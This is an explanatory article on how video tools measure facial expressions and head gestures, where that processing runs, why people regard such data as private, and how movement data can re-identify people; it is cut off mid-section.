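# Privacy of facial and head-gesture data in AI video analysis: on-device and cloud processing, and what users prefer

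## What does a video analysis tool take from a face and a moving head?

Facial and head-gesture analysis software measures how a person's face and head move on video, and is often used to draw conclusions from the movement. It needs only a webcam and an ordinary computer. The software finds the face in each frame, locates the eyes, brows and mouth, and works out which way the head points. It then turns these measurements into readable labels or scores, such as "smiling", "nodded twice" or an engagement score.

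Presenters use such tools because a remote audience is hard to read. *CalmResponses* (2022) describes a system that detects nods through each viewer's browser and displays the audience's combined reactions. Employers apply the technique to recorded job interviews, in which applicants answer on-screen questions alone in front of a phone. In *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying*, Suen, Hung and colleagues (2026) trained models on the facial expressions and head movements of 121 applicants in Taiwan to estimate how honestly each had presented themselves, treating the applicants' own questionnaire answers as the truth. Usability researchers film people trying out a website because a frown may indicate a design problem. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, also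 lists advertising, online teaching, driver monitoring and the assessment of pain or depression as uses.

All these settings involve a *person on camera*, whose face and head the software measures, and a *host*, who switches the tool on and sees the results. The *provider* is the company that makes or runs the tool. In a recorded interview, the applicant is the person on camera, the employer is the host, and the company behind the interview platform is the provider. The person on camera often had no say in which tool was used and may never see the results. The host and the person on camera are sometimes the same person, as when someone rehearses a talk with a coaching app.

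### From a video frame to an expression label

Most tools use a pipeline, a fixed series of steps in which each step feeds the next. The table shows this process for one listener in an online meeting, using invented values.

| Step | Example of the output | Observation or inference? |
|---|---|---|
| Video frame | A picture of the listener and the room behind | Recording |
| Face detection | A rectangle around the face, 98% confidence | Observation |
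| Facial landmarks | Coordinates of the eye corners, brows, lips and other points | Observation |
| Head pose | Pitch −4°, yaw 1°, roll 0° | Observation |
| Action units or blendshapes | Brow lowered, 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Observation |
| Expression label | "Confused", 71% confidence | Inference |
| Head gesture | Nod, two cycles, 0.8 seconds | Observation ("agrees" would be an inference) |
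| Summary score | Engagement 64 out of 100 | Inference, plus the designer's choice of weights |

An observation in this sense can still be wrong, because it is a model's estimate. But anyone with the video can check whether the brow went down, while they would need more than the video to check whether the listener was confused.

A face detector detects that a face is present, but not whose it is. Identifying the person takes a separate step, face recognition, which many tools omit. A detector may also pick up bystanders, such as a flatmate who walks past in the background of a meeting. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, for example, offers a service that returns details for the 100 largest faces in a picture, according to its *detect-faces* documentation.

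A second model locates the *facial landmarks* inside the rectangle, which are the coordinates of fixed points on the face. The model described in Google's *Face landmark detection guide* estimates 478 points in three dimensions. That makes 1,434 numbers per frame, or about 43,000 per second at the common rate of 30 frames a second.

A video analysis tool can calculate *head pose* from the same landmarks. In *CCDb-HG*, a collection of annotated conversations, Vuillecard, Farkhondeh and colleagues (2024) fitted a standard three-dimensional face to the landmarks and calculated its rotation as three angles. Pitch is the head's rotation up or down, yaw is its rotation left or right, and roll is the sideways tilt that brings an ear towards the shoulder.

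There are two competing vocabularies for describing facial movements. The older is the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. Human coders originally applied it by eye. It breaks facial behaviour into *action units*, each produced by one muscle or a small group of muscles. AU4 is a lowered brow, and AU12 is a pull on the corners of the lips. IEEE's *Action units* explains that the codes describe anatomical movement, not emotion, pain or intent. Somebody who lowers their brow may be angry or may be having trouble seeing without their glasses.

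The newer vocabulary comes from animation. A *blendshape* is a number that shows how far one facial movement has gone. Apple's *blendShapes* documentation defines the scale as running from 0.0, the neutral position, to 1.0, the maximum. Google's software computes 52 blendshapes from the landmarks. The nearest equivalents of AU4 in Apple's set are two numbers, one for each eyebrow. Because developers designed blendshapes to drive cartoon characters, a stored series of them can replay a person's expressions on another face.

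The *expression label* is the tool's interpretation of facial movement. The labels in AWS's service include happy, sad, angry and confused, each with a confidence level. AWS warns in its *FaceDetail* documentation that the label concerns the appearance of the face and that developers should not treat it as a finding about the person's inner state, since someone who pulls a sad face might not be sad. Georgiou and colleagues make the same distinction across the whole research field, separating the recognition of displayed expressions from the inference of hidden states such as felt emotion, pain or engagement.

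Products can easily slide from labelling an expression to claiming a state of mind, because the same word is used for both. People read "confused" on a dashboard as a fact about the listener. The label given to a movement is also partly a matter of choice. In *GLARE* (2026), a project that trains synthetic listeners on footage of real conversations, a lowered brow counts towards "frowning", while *AffectiveSpotlight* (2021), a prototype for online presentations, takes the same movement as a sign of confusion. Neither can rule out that the listener lowered their brow because of a bright window behind the screen.

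A single frame can reveal more than an expression. On request, AWS's service estimates age range and gender, detects a beard or glasses, and gives the direction of the eyes. *A Multimodal Emotion Sensing Platform for Building Emotion-Aware Applications* (McDuff, Rowan and colleagues, 2019) describes a Microsoft research platform that also estimated heart rate, using slight changes in the colour of the face over about 20 seconds. A host who only wanted to count smiles may therefore have a tool that can collect much more, depending on which options the provider has switched on.

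General vision-language models, which take a picture and a question in plain words, can label an expression without the pipeline or any special training for the task. In *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026) showed eleven such models 2,500 computer-generated portraits and asked of each one "Does this face express X?" for 40 emotions. They took the probability each model gave to "yes" as its answer. On the five emotions where human experts agreed most, every model matched an individual expert better than a second expert did. The portraits were still images of people who do not exist, so the result applies to displayed expressions, not to nods or feelings. It does mean that anyone with a frame of video and a general model can analyze expressions without a product built for it. Because these models skip the pipeline's intermediate steps, there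 is no brow measurement to inspect when an answer looks odd.

### How software recognises a nod

A *head gesture* is a meaningful movement of the head over time. Vuillecard and colleagues define a nod as an up-and-down rotation in pitch, quick or repeated, and a shake as a rapid side-to-side rotation in yaw. A turn is also a rotation in yaw, but the head moves to a new direction without repeating the motion.

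Given these definitions, one frame is not enough to identify a head gesture. A frame from the middle of a nod shows a head pointing slightly down, but so does a frame of someone reading their notes, and only the frames that follow distinguish the two. A lowered brow or a smile is visible in a single frame, and many expression models use only one. Developers still tend to smooth expression scores over several frames, as *GLARE* does, because a face caught in the middle of a word can look like a grimace.

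The method in *GLARE* is typical of detectors that use explicit rules. To detect a nod, it first tracks the height of the head in each frame from stable points such as the nose tip and chin, and divides by the size of the face to correct for distance from the camera. It then smooths the series over about a tenth of a second to remove jitter, and finds the points where the head switches between moving up and moving down. It keeps a stretch of movement only if the swing is large enough and the duration plausible, and gives preference to rhythms near half a second per nod. It detects shakes the same way, using sideways movement.

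The pitch angle works equally well as the input. Here is one second of made-up pitch data at 30 frames a second, after smoothing. Zero is the resting position, and negative numbers mean the chin has dropped.

| Frames | Pitch in degrees |
|---|---|
| 0–9 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.0, −0.6, −1.6, −2.8, −3.7, −4.1, −3.9, −3.3 |
| 10–19 | −2.5, −1.6, −0.9, −0.4, −0.2, −0.5, −1.1, −1.9, −2.7, −3.3 |
| 20–29 | −3.6, −3.7, −3.3, −2.5, −1.6, −0.8, −0.3, 0.0, 0.1, 0.0 |

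Subtract each value from the one after it, and the sign of the difference gives the direction of movement. The sign flips five times, at frames 1, 7, 14, 21 and 28. Now set a minimum swing of one degree on both sides of a reversal. Frames 1 and 28 drop out, because the head moved only a tenth of a degree on one side of each, which is noise. Three reversals remain:

- Frame 7: the head has fallen 4.2 degrees and starts to rise.
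- Frame 14: it has risen 3.9 degrees and starts to fall.
- Frame 21: it has fallen 3.5 degrees and rises again, by 3.8 degrees, to where it began.

The head went down and up twice. The two lowest points are 14 frames apart, or 0.47 seconds, which is close to the expected rhythm. If yaw barely changed during the same second, the software reports "nod".

Real nods are about this small. In *Real-time Generation of Listener Nodding via Prediction of Kinematic Parameters*, Kato, Inoue and colleagues (2026) measured 8,581 nods in recordings of attentive listening in Japanese. The mean range was 0.0706 radians, or about four degrees, and 51% of the nods had only a single cycle. A detector that follows the rule above and requires three reversals would miss about half of them, but one that accepts a single dip would also count a glance at the keyboard. Vuillecard and colleagues describe this confusion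 and a similar one in group conversations, where a quick look at a third person resembles a head shake. They address it by tracking the eyes as well, because the gaze often stays fixed during a nod, whereas the eyes and head move together in a glance. A more accurate nod counter may therefore have to collect additional data about where the person on camera is looking.

Other detectors learn the pattern from examples. Kapoor and Picard (2001), in *A Real-Time Head Nod and Shake Detector*, tracked the pupils with an infrared camera and fed the directions of movement to a statistical model of sequences. Langholz and Brasher (2018), in *Real-time on-device nod and shake recognition*, used a phone to run a small neural network on the last four seconds of pitch and yaw, at 60 readings a second. *CalmResponses* uses only the position of the nose tip. These systems need to keep only one or two numbers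 per frame for a few seconds, and the software can discard each picture once it has those numbers.

Detecting a nod does not establish what it meant. *Head, posture, and full-body gestures in unscripted dyadic conversations in noise* (2025) describes nodding as a signal of reception and agreement, which are different things. People nod to show that they are following, including when they are about to object. A tool that reports "agrees" instead of "nodded twice" is adding a guess to what it observed.

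The last step summarizes the measurements so that a busy host can take them in. McDuff and colleagues' platform averages its measurements over each second. *AffectiveSpotlight* gives nods and apparent confusion a high weight and neutral faces a low one, and every 15 seconds it shows the presenter the listener with the highest total. A summary score includes the errors of each earlier step, and the weights chosen by its designer reflect an opinion of what a good listener looks like, but the host usually sees neither the errors nor the opinion.

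### Where the analysis runs

The same pipeline can run in different places, and the clearest way to tell the arrangements apart is to ask what crosses the network.

With *on-device* or *local processing*, the model runs on the computer, phone or headset of the person on camera. No video leaves the device for the analysis, and in the strict case no results leave it either. With *cloud processing*, the video or individual pictures go to a remote server, and the model runs there. For instance, a developer who calls AWS's face detection sends the image or points to a copy already in Amazon's storage. With *hybrid processing*, the device does part of the work and sends on *derived data*, meaning anything computed from the video, such as landmarks or a count of nods.

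Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues (2026) write in *Facial Affect Analysis for Service-Oriented Systems* that cloud processing supports heavier models and central updates, while on-device processing gives quick responses and transfers less raw video. They expect many real systems to combine the two, running fast analysis locally and keeping longer-term statistics on a server.

A system described as local can still be this kind of hybrid. McDuff and colleagues' platform, which the paper presents as the local option, could run on a Windows computer and stored no raw video or audio. But it logged its one-second averages to a cloud server and sent stretches of speech to a cloud service for transcription. It is hybrid if judged by what crosses the network, because a running record of the person's expressions left the machine.

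In a video call, each person's picture travels to the other participants whether or not anyone analyses it. A host's laptop can run the whole pipeline on the incoming video, and the provider could then truthfully advertise that no cloud server does the analysis. This is not on-device processing in the sense above, because the video has already left the device of the person on camera and the host ends up with the measurements.

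## Why do many people regard expressions and nods as personal?

Someone who turns on a webcam for a meeting expects the other participants to see their face. Many people still object when software measures their face, even if nobody keeps the video. They have several reasons, some stronger than others.

### What a face gives away

People have more control over their words than over their facial movements. *Smile for the Camera* (Sedenberg and Chuang, 2017) describes expressions as a mixture of social signals and involuntary reflexes. An employee who learns during a video call that the company has dropped their project may keep a steady voice but still wince, revealing a reaction they would rather have hidden from colleagues.

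This reason fits a wince better than a nod, since listeners often nod so that the speaker will notice and carry on. People mind who sees them wince because others can read a feeling into it. Being involuntary is not enough to make a movement private, as blinking is usually involuntary too and hardly anyone minds who sees it.

Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023), in *Emotion AI at Work*, examined that worry among employees. "Emotion AI" is the commercial name for software that infers emotions from faces, voices, text or bodily signals. The researchers interviewed 15 American workers for about 90 minutes each. Six knew their employer used such software, and the other nine imagined it added to the monitoring they already had at work. The workers distinguished between the emotions they show and those they feel. They understood why an employer would care about what they show, since looking professional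 is part of many jobs, but they thought their feelings were none of the employer's business. Some likened them to medical information. One participant didn't mind a staff survey about feelings, because she could decide whether to answer. A teacher objected even to software that might reveal she was happy in her work.

Roemmich and colleagues call this interest *emotional privacy*, meaning privacy over one's own emotions. The concern is much older than the software. The legal scholars Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis mentioned emotions 12 times in their 1890 work on a right to privacy, according to *Technical Solutions to Emotion AI's Privacy Harms* (Chowdhary, Ingber and Andalibi, 2025).

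Head movement can also suggest that a listener has stopped paying attention. This is perhaps the least sympathetic reason to object, because a teacher or presenter has a fair interest in whether anyone is following. But the yaw angle is the same whether a participant turns to a second screen to answer email, turns to it to read the document under discussion, or looks away to check on a child at home. The person on camera may have to explain movements that nobody would have questioned in a meeting room.

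### From a passing look to a score

A colleague who notices a bored look has usually forgotten it by the next day, but software can store the look as a number. If it gives each of ten participants one engagement score per weekly meeting, it produces 520 scores a year, and a manager who attended none of the meetings can sort the scores from highest to lowest.

People who know they are being scored may change their expressions to suit the scores. A customer service representative told Roemmich and colleagues that the software monitoring her calls prompted her to smile more. The Institute for the Future of Work warns that students may mask their confusion, which would deprive a teacher of the most useful signal. This objection is much weaker against a tool that keeps no data. If a presenter sees only the audience's combined reactions, as in *CalmResponses*, and the tool deletes them when the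 call ends, the manager has no records to sort.

The person on camera often did not choose the analysis. *Understanding Privacy Attitudes and Concerns Towards Remote Communications During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Emami-Naeini, Francisco and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 220 people from around the world in May 2020, when many had just begun to work and study from home. Most had little say over the conferencing tool or the use of their webcam and microphone, even in ordinary video calls. When a call also includes expression analysis, people can hardly refuse it if they have never heard of it, and according to Georgia Tech (2025), most people do not know that emotion AI exists.

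Consent does not remove the discomfort, though. In *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, a manuscript under review, Roemmich and Andalibi surveyed two groups of Americans in 2021 and early 2022. One group of 300 matched the population in age, sex and race, and the other group of 385 was made up of people of colour, people with experience of mental illness and members of gender minorities. Participants rated their comfort from 0 to 100 with 56 uses of emotion inference at work and in health care. They were asked to assume that they had consented and that nobody would share the data unless a scenario stated otherwise. Their judgements were still generally unfavourable. Employees who need the job may also feel unable to refuse consent.

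### One nod, two flows of information

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* helps explain why a visible movement can still be private. On this view, a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of its setting. A patient loses no privacy by showing a doctor a rash, but does lose privacy if the doctor then describes the rash to the patient's employer.

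*Did you know this camera tracks your mood?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) lists the five parameters that describe a flow in this theory. Changing any of them is likely to break a norm. The table applies them to one nod during a presentation.

| Parameter | The speaker sees the nod | Software logs the nod |
|---|---|---|
| Subject (whom the information is about) | The listener | The listener |
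| Sender | The listener, by nodding | The software, by measuring the video |
| Recipient | The speaker and others in the call | The host, and perhaps a manager or the provider |
| Attribute (the type of information) | "I follow, go on" | Time, size and number of nods, perhaps an engagement score |
| Transmission principle (the conditions of the flow) | A passing signal within a conversation | Storage, comparison and later use, under terms the listener may not have read |

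Only the subject stays the same. Under the theory, a changed parameter is a reason to look more closely, so a logged nod is not always a violation. Suppose a blind presenter uses software that announces when a listener nods. The software is a new sender, but the nod reaches the person it was meant for, with roughly the meaning the listener intended. The case is quite different if the same software sends a monthly nod count to the human resources department.

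Roemmich and Andalibi argue that the theory needs a sixth parameter, purpose. In their survey, participants' comfort changed with the reason for the analysis, even when the employer, the data and the promise of confidentiality stayed the same. At work, participants rated their comfort about six points higher for inferences about the mental health of a whole group than for inferences about individuals. This disagreement is partly about labels, since Zhang and colleagues include conditions on how information may be used in the transmission principle. A harder problem is that new technology may have no settled norms to break. Zhang and colleagues note that norms also differ between cultures and change over time.

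Contextual integrity also bears on the objection that a face in a meeting is already visible to everyone. In *Ethical Considerations of Facial Expression Recognition AI for Human-Robot Interactions*, Bryant and Howard describe a version of this argument, in which robots may respond to a smile or frown because people display it publicly, provided that the robots do not infer the underlying emotion. They rate the privacy risk of this approach as low, but they also want people to know when a robot is observing them and what happens to the data.

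Sedenberg and Chuang reply that expressions were public only in a limited sense, because the people nearby saw them briefly and interpreted them vaguely. Nobody in a twelve-person meeting studies one participant's brow for an hour, but software can examine all 108,000 frames of that hour at the common rate of 30 frames per second. The objection that expressions are already visible works well for a tool that shows the speaker a nod and then discards the data. It does not justify a lasting record or a score, because no one in the meeting could see those on the listener's face.

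### What people accept and refuse

Zhang and colleagues asked people about video analysis in places where they might encounter it. For ten days in 2019, each of 123 adults in Pittsburgh carried a phone with an app that tracked their location. When a participant confirmed that they were at a shop, gym, workplace or other venue, the app described a plausible use of cameras there. The participant then rated their surprise and comfort and said whether they would allow it. The team collected responses to 2,328 such scenarios.

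Close to 70% would have allowed ordinary surveillance cameras with no analysis. Barely 20% would have allowed an employer to evaluate productivity using emotion analysis and facial recognition. After adjusting for differences between participants and between scenarios, the odds of refusal (refusals divided by acceptances) were 23.5 times as high for productivity as for ordinary cameras, and 29 times as high for health predictions. Purpose was more strongly related to people's decisions than any other feature of the scenarios.

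Some uses of facial analysis met less resistance. Refusals did not rise significantly when venues such as cinemas and museums measured visitors' engagement, the study's closest equivalent to an audience-reaction tool. But only 23 scenarios were of this kind, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. The participants were also mostly young and well educated, and they judged descriptions of cameras, not working systems.

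More recent American evidence supports this. The University of Michigan's *Feeling unheard* (2025) summarises a survey of nearly 600 people about emotion AI in 11 settings, including workplaces, job interviews, schools and cars. Comfort was low in all of them, even in health care, where it was highest. People were somewhat more comfortable with software that detects happiness or surprise. Marginalised groups were less comfortable overall, but people of colour were more comfortable than white respondents in most settings, though not in job interviews.

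*On manipulation by emotional AI* (Bakir, Laffer and colleagues, 2024) reports on ten focus groups with 46 people, followed by a survey of a representative sample of 2,068 UK adults. Large majorities were concerned that companies could use emotion profiling to manipulate people through social media or children's toys. Someone with this concern may object even to a system that reads their mood correctly and never shows the result to anyone they know, because a company could still use the result to influence them.

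These studies mainly concern emotion, so they are weaker evidence about a tool that only counts nods. Roemmich and Andalibi found that the data source matters a little. In the representative group, participants were 2.7 points more comfortable with workplace analysis of speech and text than of facial images. In the other group, the difference was 4.3 points. (The manuscript's introduction states the opposite, but the regression results are clear.) These differences are small compared with the general dislike of emotion inference from any source.

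### Identifying a person and inferring an emotion

Some people object to emotion analysis because it could identify them, and others would object even if it could not. Andrew McStay, who studies emotional AI at Bangor University, surveyed 2,000 people in the UK about both concerns. According to LSE Business Review's *Tech firms want to detect your emotions* (2017), 50.6% were "not OK" with any form of emotion capture. Another 30.6% accepted it if the application did not identify them, and 8.2% accepted a link between emotion data and their identity. The rest did not know.

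Anonymity would therefore have satisfied about three people in ten and left half the population opposed. McStay asked about advertising, games, films, social media and phones before video meetings became routine, so the exact shares may differ for meetings. But Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pittsburgh, where participants responded to targeted advertising in much the same way whether or not it identified them. They were more likely to refuse anonymous advertising that used traits such as race than advertising aimed at them as individuals. Three of the ten interviewees regarded the anonymous kind as profiling.

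McStay (2020) notes in *Emotional AI, soft biometrics and the surveillance of emotional life* that developers frequently claim their applications do not identify people. That claim is nearly irrelevant in a meeting, where a participant's name usually appears beneath their face. Even combining listeners' scores does little to hide individual reactions if only two people are listening. The movement data might also identify someone even if names are left out.

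Being identified is still a serious concern in itself. For *Through Their Eyes*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people in China about AI systems that infer personal details from social media videos. Eight worried that such systems could identify them and expose them to harassment. The paper lists harm from inaccurate inferences as a separate concern.

Chowdhary and colleagues reviewed 62 technical papers on privacy in emotion AI and found that 39 described the input, such as facial video, as sensitive. Far fewer described the inferred emotion that way. A developer who takes the majority's view may protect the video but still reveal to the host which people looked anxious.

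### Do faces show emotions?

So far the workers' complaint has depended on the assumption that software can detect what they feel, and so do many emotion AI systems. Chowdhary and colleagues trace most of these systems to basic emotion theory, which reduces human emotional experience to six emotions. The systems look for each emotion's characteristic expression. Psychologists dispute the theory, and its critics often cite a 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues. Bakir and colleagues cite it for the "highly questionable accuracy" of emotion recognition in adults and children.

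The dispute is partly about reliability, or whether people who feel an emotion usually make the expected face. According to an expert cited by Tech Brew, Americans scowl only about a third of the time when they are angry. The dispute is also about specificity, or whether a face appears only with that emotion. A scowl is not specific to anger, since people also scowl when they concentrate.

A calculation shows how these two problems combine. Suppose that in 1,000 moments from work meetings, a participant is angry in 50 and scowls in a third of those, about 17. The participant also scowls in 10% of the other 950 moments, or 95, because they are thinking or the screen is too bright. A detector that finds every scowl and labels it "angry" would be right 17 times out of 112, or about 15% of the time. Detecting scowls more accurately would not help, because the errors come from treating every scowl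 as anger. Apart from the one-third figure, these numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever an emotion is uncommon and its supposed expression has other causes.

Some research does suggest that faces carry shared information. Sedenberg and Chuang cite research that found few differences between cultures in how people identify emotional expressions, though they also cite research showing that the intensity of expressions and the accompanying eye movements vary by culture. But people may agree that a face looks angry even when the person isn't. Software can also misjudge what people feel. Roemmich and colleagues cite a study that compared software with employees' own reports and found that leading emotion metrics failed to detect emotions accurately. The evidence therefore supports reading expressions much more strongly than it supports inferring feelings from them.

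### Why a wrong inference can still harm privacy

Software that often misreads expressions can still intrude on privacy. It has to monitor the person's face, and people may act on its wrong conclusions in ways that pressure the person to reveal private information. For example, an employee might frown through a meeting because of a migraine. If the software reports that she is hostile to the new plan and her manager asks why, she can either accept the false label or correct it by disclosing a health problem she had kept to herself.

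Many people already control their expressions at work to keep their feelings private. Workers interviewed by Roemmich and colleagues described having to do this more thoroughly under constant analysis, whether or not the software works well, because they cannot tell which movement will count against them.

Better accuracy would remove the false labels but make the analysis more intrusive. Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* that some harms would persist even if developers fixed problems with accuracy and bias. For example, the teacher who did not want her employer to know that she was happy was not complaining about errors.

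### Who welcomes the analysis?

A substantial minority sees something to gain. Bryant and Howard list possible benefits in education, in the diagnosis and treatment of mental illness, and in detecting drowsy drivers. Some advocates also expect a good system to be more objective than human judgement. Their view is worth considering because a human interviewer can misread a nervous applicant as easily as software can, and usually leaves no measurement that others can check.

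People find some uses more acceptable than others. In Roemmich and Andalibi's workplace scenarios, respondents were six to seven points more comfortable when the purpose was to detect a risk of harm to others than when it was to give the employer general insights into wellbeing. In the representative group, people under treatment for a mental illness were also about six points more comfortable with workplace emotion inference than people with no mental illness, but the second group of respondents showed no such difference. Some people under treatment may hope for earlier support. Interactions' *Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* (2025) reports that a third of respondents saw no benefit to themselves as employees, while others saw some benefit but had serious concerns.

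Familiarity with the technology can make people more or less willing to accept it. By the end of the Pittsburgh study, 74 of the 123 participants felt more aware of what cameras could do, and about one in nine of those 74 said they had learned about benefits. One participant who had started out very uncomfortable with facial recognition came to think it could be helpful with safeguards against abuse. Overall, however, participants became more likely to refuse as the days went on.

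## Can a person be identified, or a health condition inferred, from facial and head movement alone?

Software can often identify a person by comparing thousands of recordings of head angles, although nobody could name someone by reading the angles themselves. Developers often treat movement data as anonymous once their software has deleted the picture. In *FacePsy*, Islam and Bae (2024) present a phone app that looks for signs of depression in facial behaviour and head pose. They argue that landmarks, muscle movements and head angles describe what a face is doing without revealing whose face it is.

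Removing names from movement data doesn't protect people if anyone can match the movements to a recording with a name on it. For example, a usability researcher might delete the videos and publish the landmarks under participant numbers, or a provider might store measurements from many customers' meetings under random codes.

### How software recognises a person by movement

In *Personal identifiability of user tracking data during observation of 360-degree VR video* (Miller, Herrera and colleagues, 2020), participants wore a virtual-reality headset and held a controller in each hand while they watched short videos and answered questions. The equipment recorded the position and rotation of the head and both hands 90 times a second.

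The researchers cut each recording into one-second windows and calculated the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation of every measurement in each window. With six measurements for each of three tracked objects, this gave 90 numbers per window, known as *features*. The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, on windows labelled with the participant's identity. For a new recording, the classifier predicted a participant for each second, and the most frequent prediction was used as the result.

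Voting works well even when the individual guesses are poor. Suppose a 20-second recording of Ana produces eight votes for Ana, four for Ben and one each for eight other people. Ana wins the vote even though 12 of the 20 guesses are wrong. Identification therefore tends to be more reliable with longer recordings.

A classifier like this can only identify people in its training data. *Versatile User Identification in Extended Reality using Pretrained Similarity-Learning* (2023) describes a similarity-learning model intended for people outside that data. The model turns each recording into a point and is trained to place recordings of the same person close together. An operator can then add someone new by storing a sample of their movement. XR Hub Würzburg's *Motion-Based User Identification* (2026) applies this approach to 49 people using five headset applications.

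### Head and hand movement in virtual reality

Using all 90 features, Miller and colleagues' system correctly identified a person out of 511 in 95.3% of cases, compared with 0.2% for random guessing. It had less than five minutes of training data per person, and the test recordings averaged about 35 seconds.

Much of this success came from body size and posture. The most useful measurement was the height of the headset, which roughly gives the wearer's height. The angle at which people held the controllers at rest also helped. All of a participant's recordings came from one visit of at most 30 minutes, during which nobody took the headset off, so the system may have partly learned how the headset sat on each person's head that day.

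Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users*, studied a much larger group with longer gaps between recordings. They used data that 55,541 players of Beat Saber, a game of slicing blocks in time to music, had uploaded to a public leaderboard. After training on five minutes of data per player, their system identified the right player 94.33% of the time from 100 seconds of movement, almost always recorded on a different day. Its accuracy was 73.20% with ten seconds of movement and about 48% with two seconds. Random guessing would be right about 0.002% of the time.

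Body size alone cannot explain this result. The researchers estimate that the eight most important features, mostly height and arm length, provide about 12 bits of information. That is enough to distinguish 4,096 (2¹²) people, but distinguishing 55,541 takes nearly 16 bits. By their measure, movement supplied 73.9% of the information the model used, and static measurements supplied 22.9%.

### What carries over to a webcam

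A webcam tool lacks the hand controllers that supplied 12 of the 18 raw measurements in both experiments, and it cannot measure a seated person's height. Miller and colleagues ran one test closer to webcam conditions, using only the pitch, yaw and roll of the head. Accuracy fell from 95.3% to 19.5%, which is still 97 times better than chance. Accuracy may be even lower when recordings are made on different days. At a desk, the software could similarly learn the position of someone's second monitor rather than how they habitually move their head.

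Beat Saber players also respond to the same blocks, so the software compares movements made during the same task. People in meetings do not perform a fixed task, although they repeat some movements. *A Large-Scale Study of Personal Identifiability of Virtual Reality Motion Over Time* (2023) mentions a login method that recognises users by how they nod, turn and tilt their heads. This suggests nods are somewhat individual. But someone logging in wants to be recognised and performs the requested gesture, which makes them much easier to identify than someone who happens to nod in a meeting.

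Both headset experiments used a *closed set*, in which the right person is always among the candidates and the system always names someone. In an open set, the right person may be missing, so the system must also be able to report no match. Suppose a provider compares an unnamed recording with 10,000 stored people, and its software wrongly reports a match for 1% of them. The provider would get about 100 false matches and at most one true match. In *SoK*, Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 papers on headset movement and privacy, 100 of them published since August 2022. They list how studies handle the number of candidates among the gaps that make the results hard to compare.

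A closed set is realistic in some workplaces, though. If 40 employees join an "anonymous" feedback session on video, the employer knows everyone in the data is on the staff list. It may also have named recordings of the same people from other meetings. In Miller and colleagues' experiment, it was easiest to pick a person out of a small group.

### Facial movement without the picture

Some headsets track the wearer's face with cameras and convert its movements into blendshape values that animate an avatar. For *FacialMotionID* (2025), Castro, Hanisch and colleagues recorded 116 people with three types of headset, in up to three sessions about a week apart. The participants read nursery rhymes aloud and imitated emoticons showing happiness, anger and fear. From the animation data alone, the researchers identified people with up to 98% balanced accuracy, a measure that gives each person equal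 weight. Random guessing would be right about 1% of the time. They could also recognise people across different types of headset.

Those participants repeated the same words while wearing head-mounted cameras. Chapariniya, Vuillecard and colleagues (2025) studied conditions much closer to an online meeting in *Investigating Identity Signals in Conversational Facial Dynamics via Disentangled Expression Features*, using clips of 1,429 people talking in unscripted video calls. They fitted a three-dimensional head model to each frame, then discarded face shape and head direction. They kept 100 numbers for expression and three for the jaw.

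The result depended heavily on whether the training and test clips came from the same call. For 678 speakers they did, and the system named the right person in 94.85% of clips. For the other 751, the clips came from different calls, and accuracy fell to 49.65%. Chance was 0.07%. (The paper describes its overall accuracy of about 60% as 458 times chance, but its own figures give about 860 times.)

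The lower figure is the better test of anonymity, because someone trying to identify a participant would usually have to compare two different calls. Matching about half the clips to the right person among 1,429 people is far too accurate for the data to count as anonymous. The higher figure may partly reflect the lighting or camera angle of a particular call. The researchers found that the estimated shape of a face changed between calls, which it should not, and that the people with the largest changes were the hardest to recognise. Accuracy also seems to have varied between speakers, since macro-F1, a score that gives every speaker equal weight, was only 28% across calls.

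The clips show people speaking, so the system could learn how each person forms words. Castro and colleagues cite earlier work in which speech revealed more about identity than silent expressions did. Neither team tested people who were only listening, so a quiet audience member may be harder to recognise than the people in these studies.

Further evidence comes from research on fraud. Software can animate one person's portrait with another person's facial movements. *Avatar fingerprinting*, which Prashnani and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the distances between facial landmarks to check whose movements are animating the portrait. *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* (2026) explains that the original method learned to group videos by that person's mannerisms, whatever face appeared on screen.

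Chapariniya, Odobez and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Expression-Aware Avatar Fingerprinting via Inter-Frame Feature Differencing*, developed a version that needs no landmarks. Their model describes each frame with a set of features, which they treat as a constant appearance *a* plus a movement *m* that changes over time. Subtracting one frame from the next removes the appearance:

(*a* + *m*₂) − (*a* + *m*₁) = *m*₂ − *m*₁

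The model reached an AUC of 0.877 on 2.6-second clips of 35 people it had never seen, compared with 0.853 for the original method. AUC is the probability that a model gives a genuine example a higher score than a false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.610 with a single frame and 0.891 with clips of about five seconds. Testing on new people answers part of the objection about closed sets. But the model only had to check a claimed identity, which is easier than finding one person among thousands, and it still gave the false example the higher score in about one pair in eight.

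Some of this success may also be an artefact. The same paper cites Sahadewa and colleagues (2026), who found that fingerprinting models can learn which dataset a video came from instead of whose movements drive it.

Less detailed measurements seem to reveal less. In Prashnani and colleagues' tests, action units identified drivers less well than landmark distances because they smoothed out small movements. Action units can still be characteristic of a person. According to the avatar study by Chapariniya and colleagues, Agarwal and colleagues (2019) modelled the action units of individual world leaders to detect fake videos. Their method needed separate training for each person, so it suits a politician with many recorded speeches better than a stranger in a meeting.

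### How much identity remains in an expression?

If expression data can identify people, a developer might try to remove the identity and keep the expression. Xu, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Facial Expression Recognition with Controlled Privacy Preservation and Feature Compensation*, using 7,442 clips of 91 actors showing six expressions. Their system alters the video so that a face recogniser can no longer identify the person, then restores details that help with recognising the expression.

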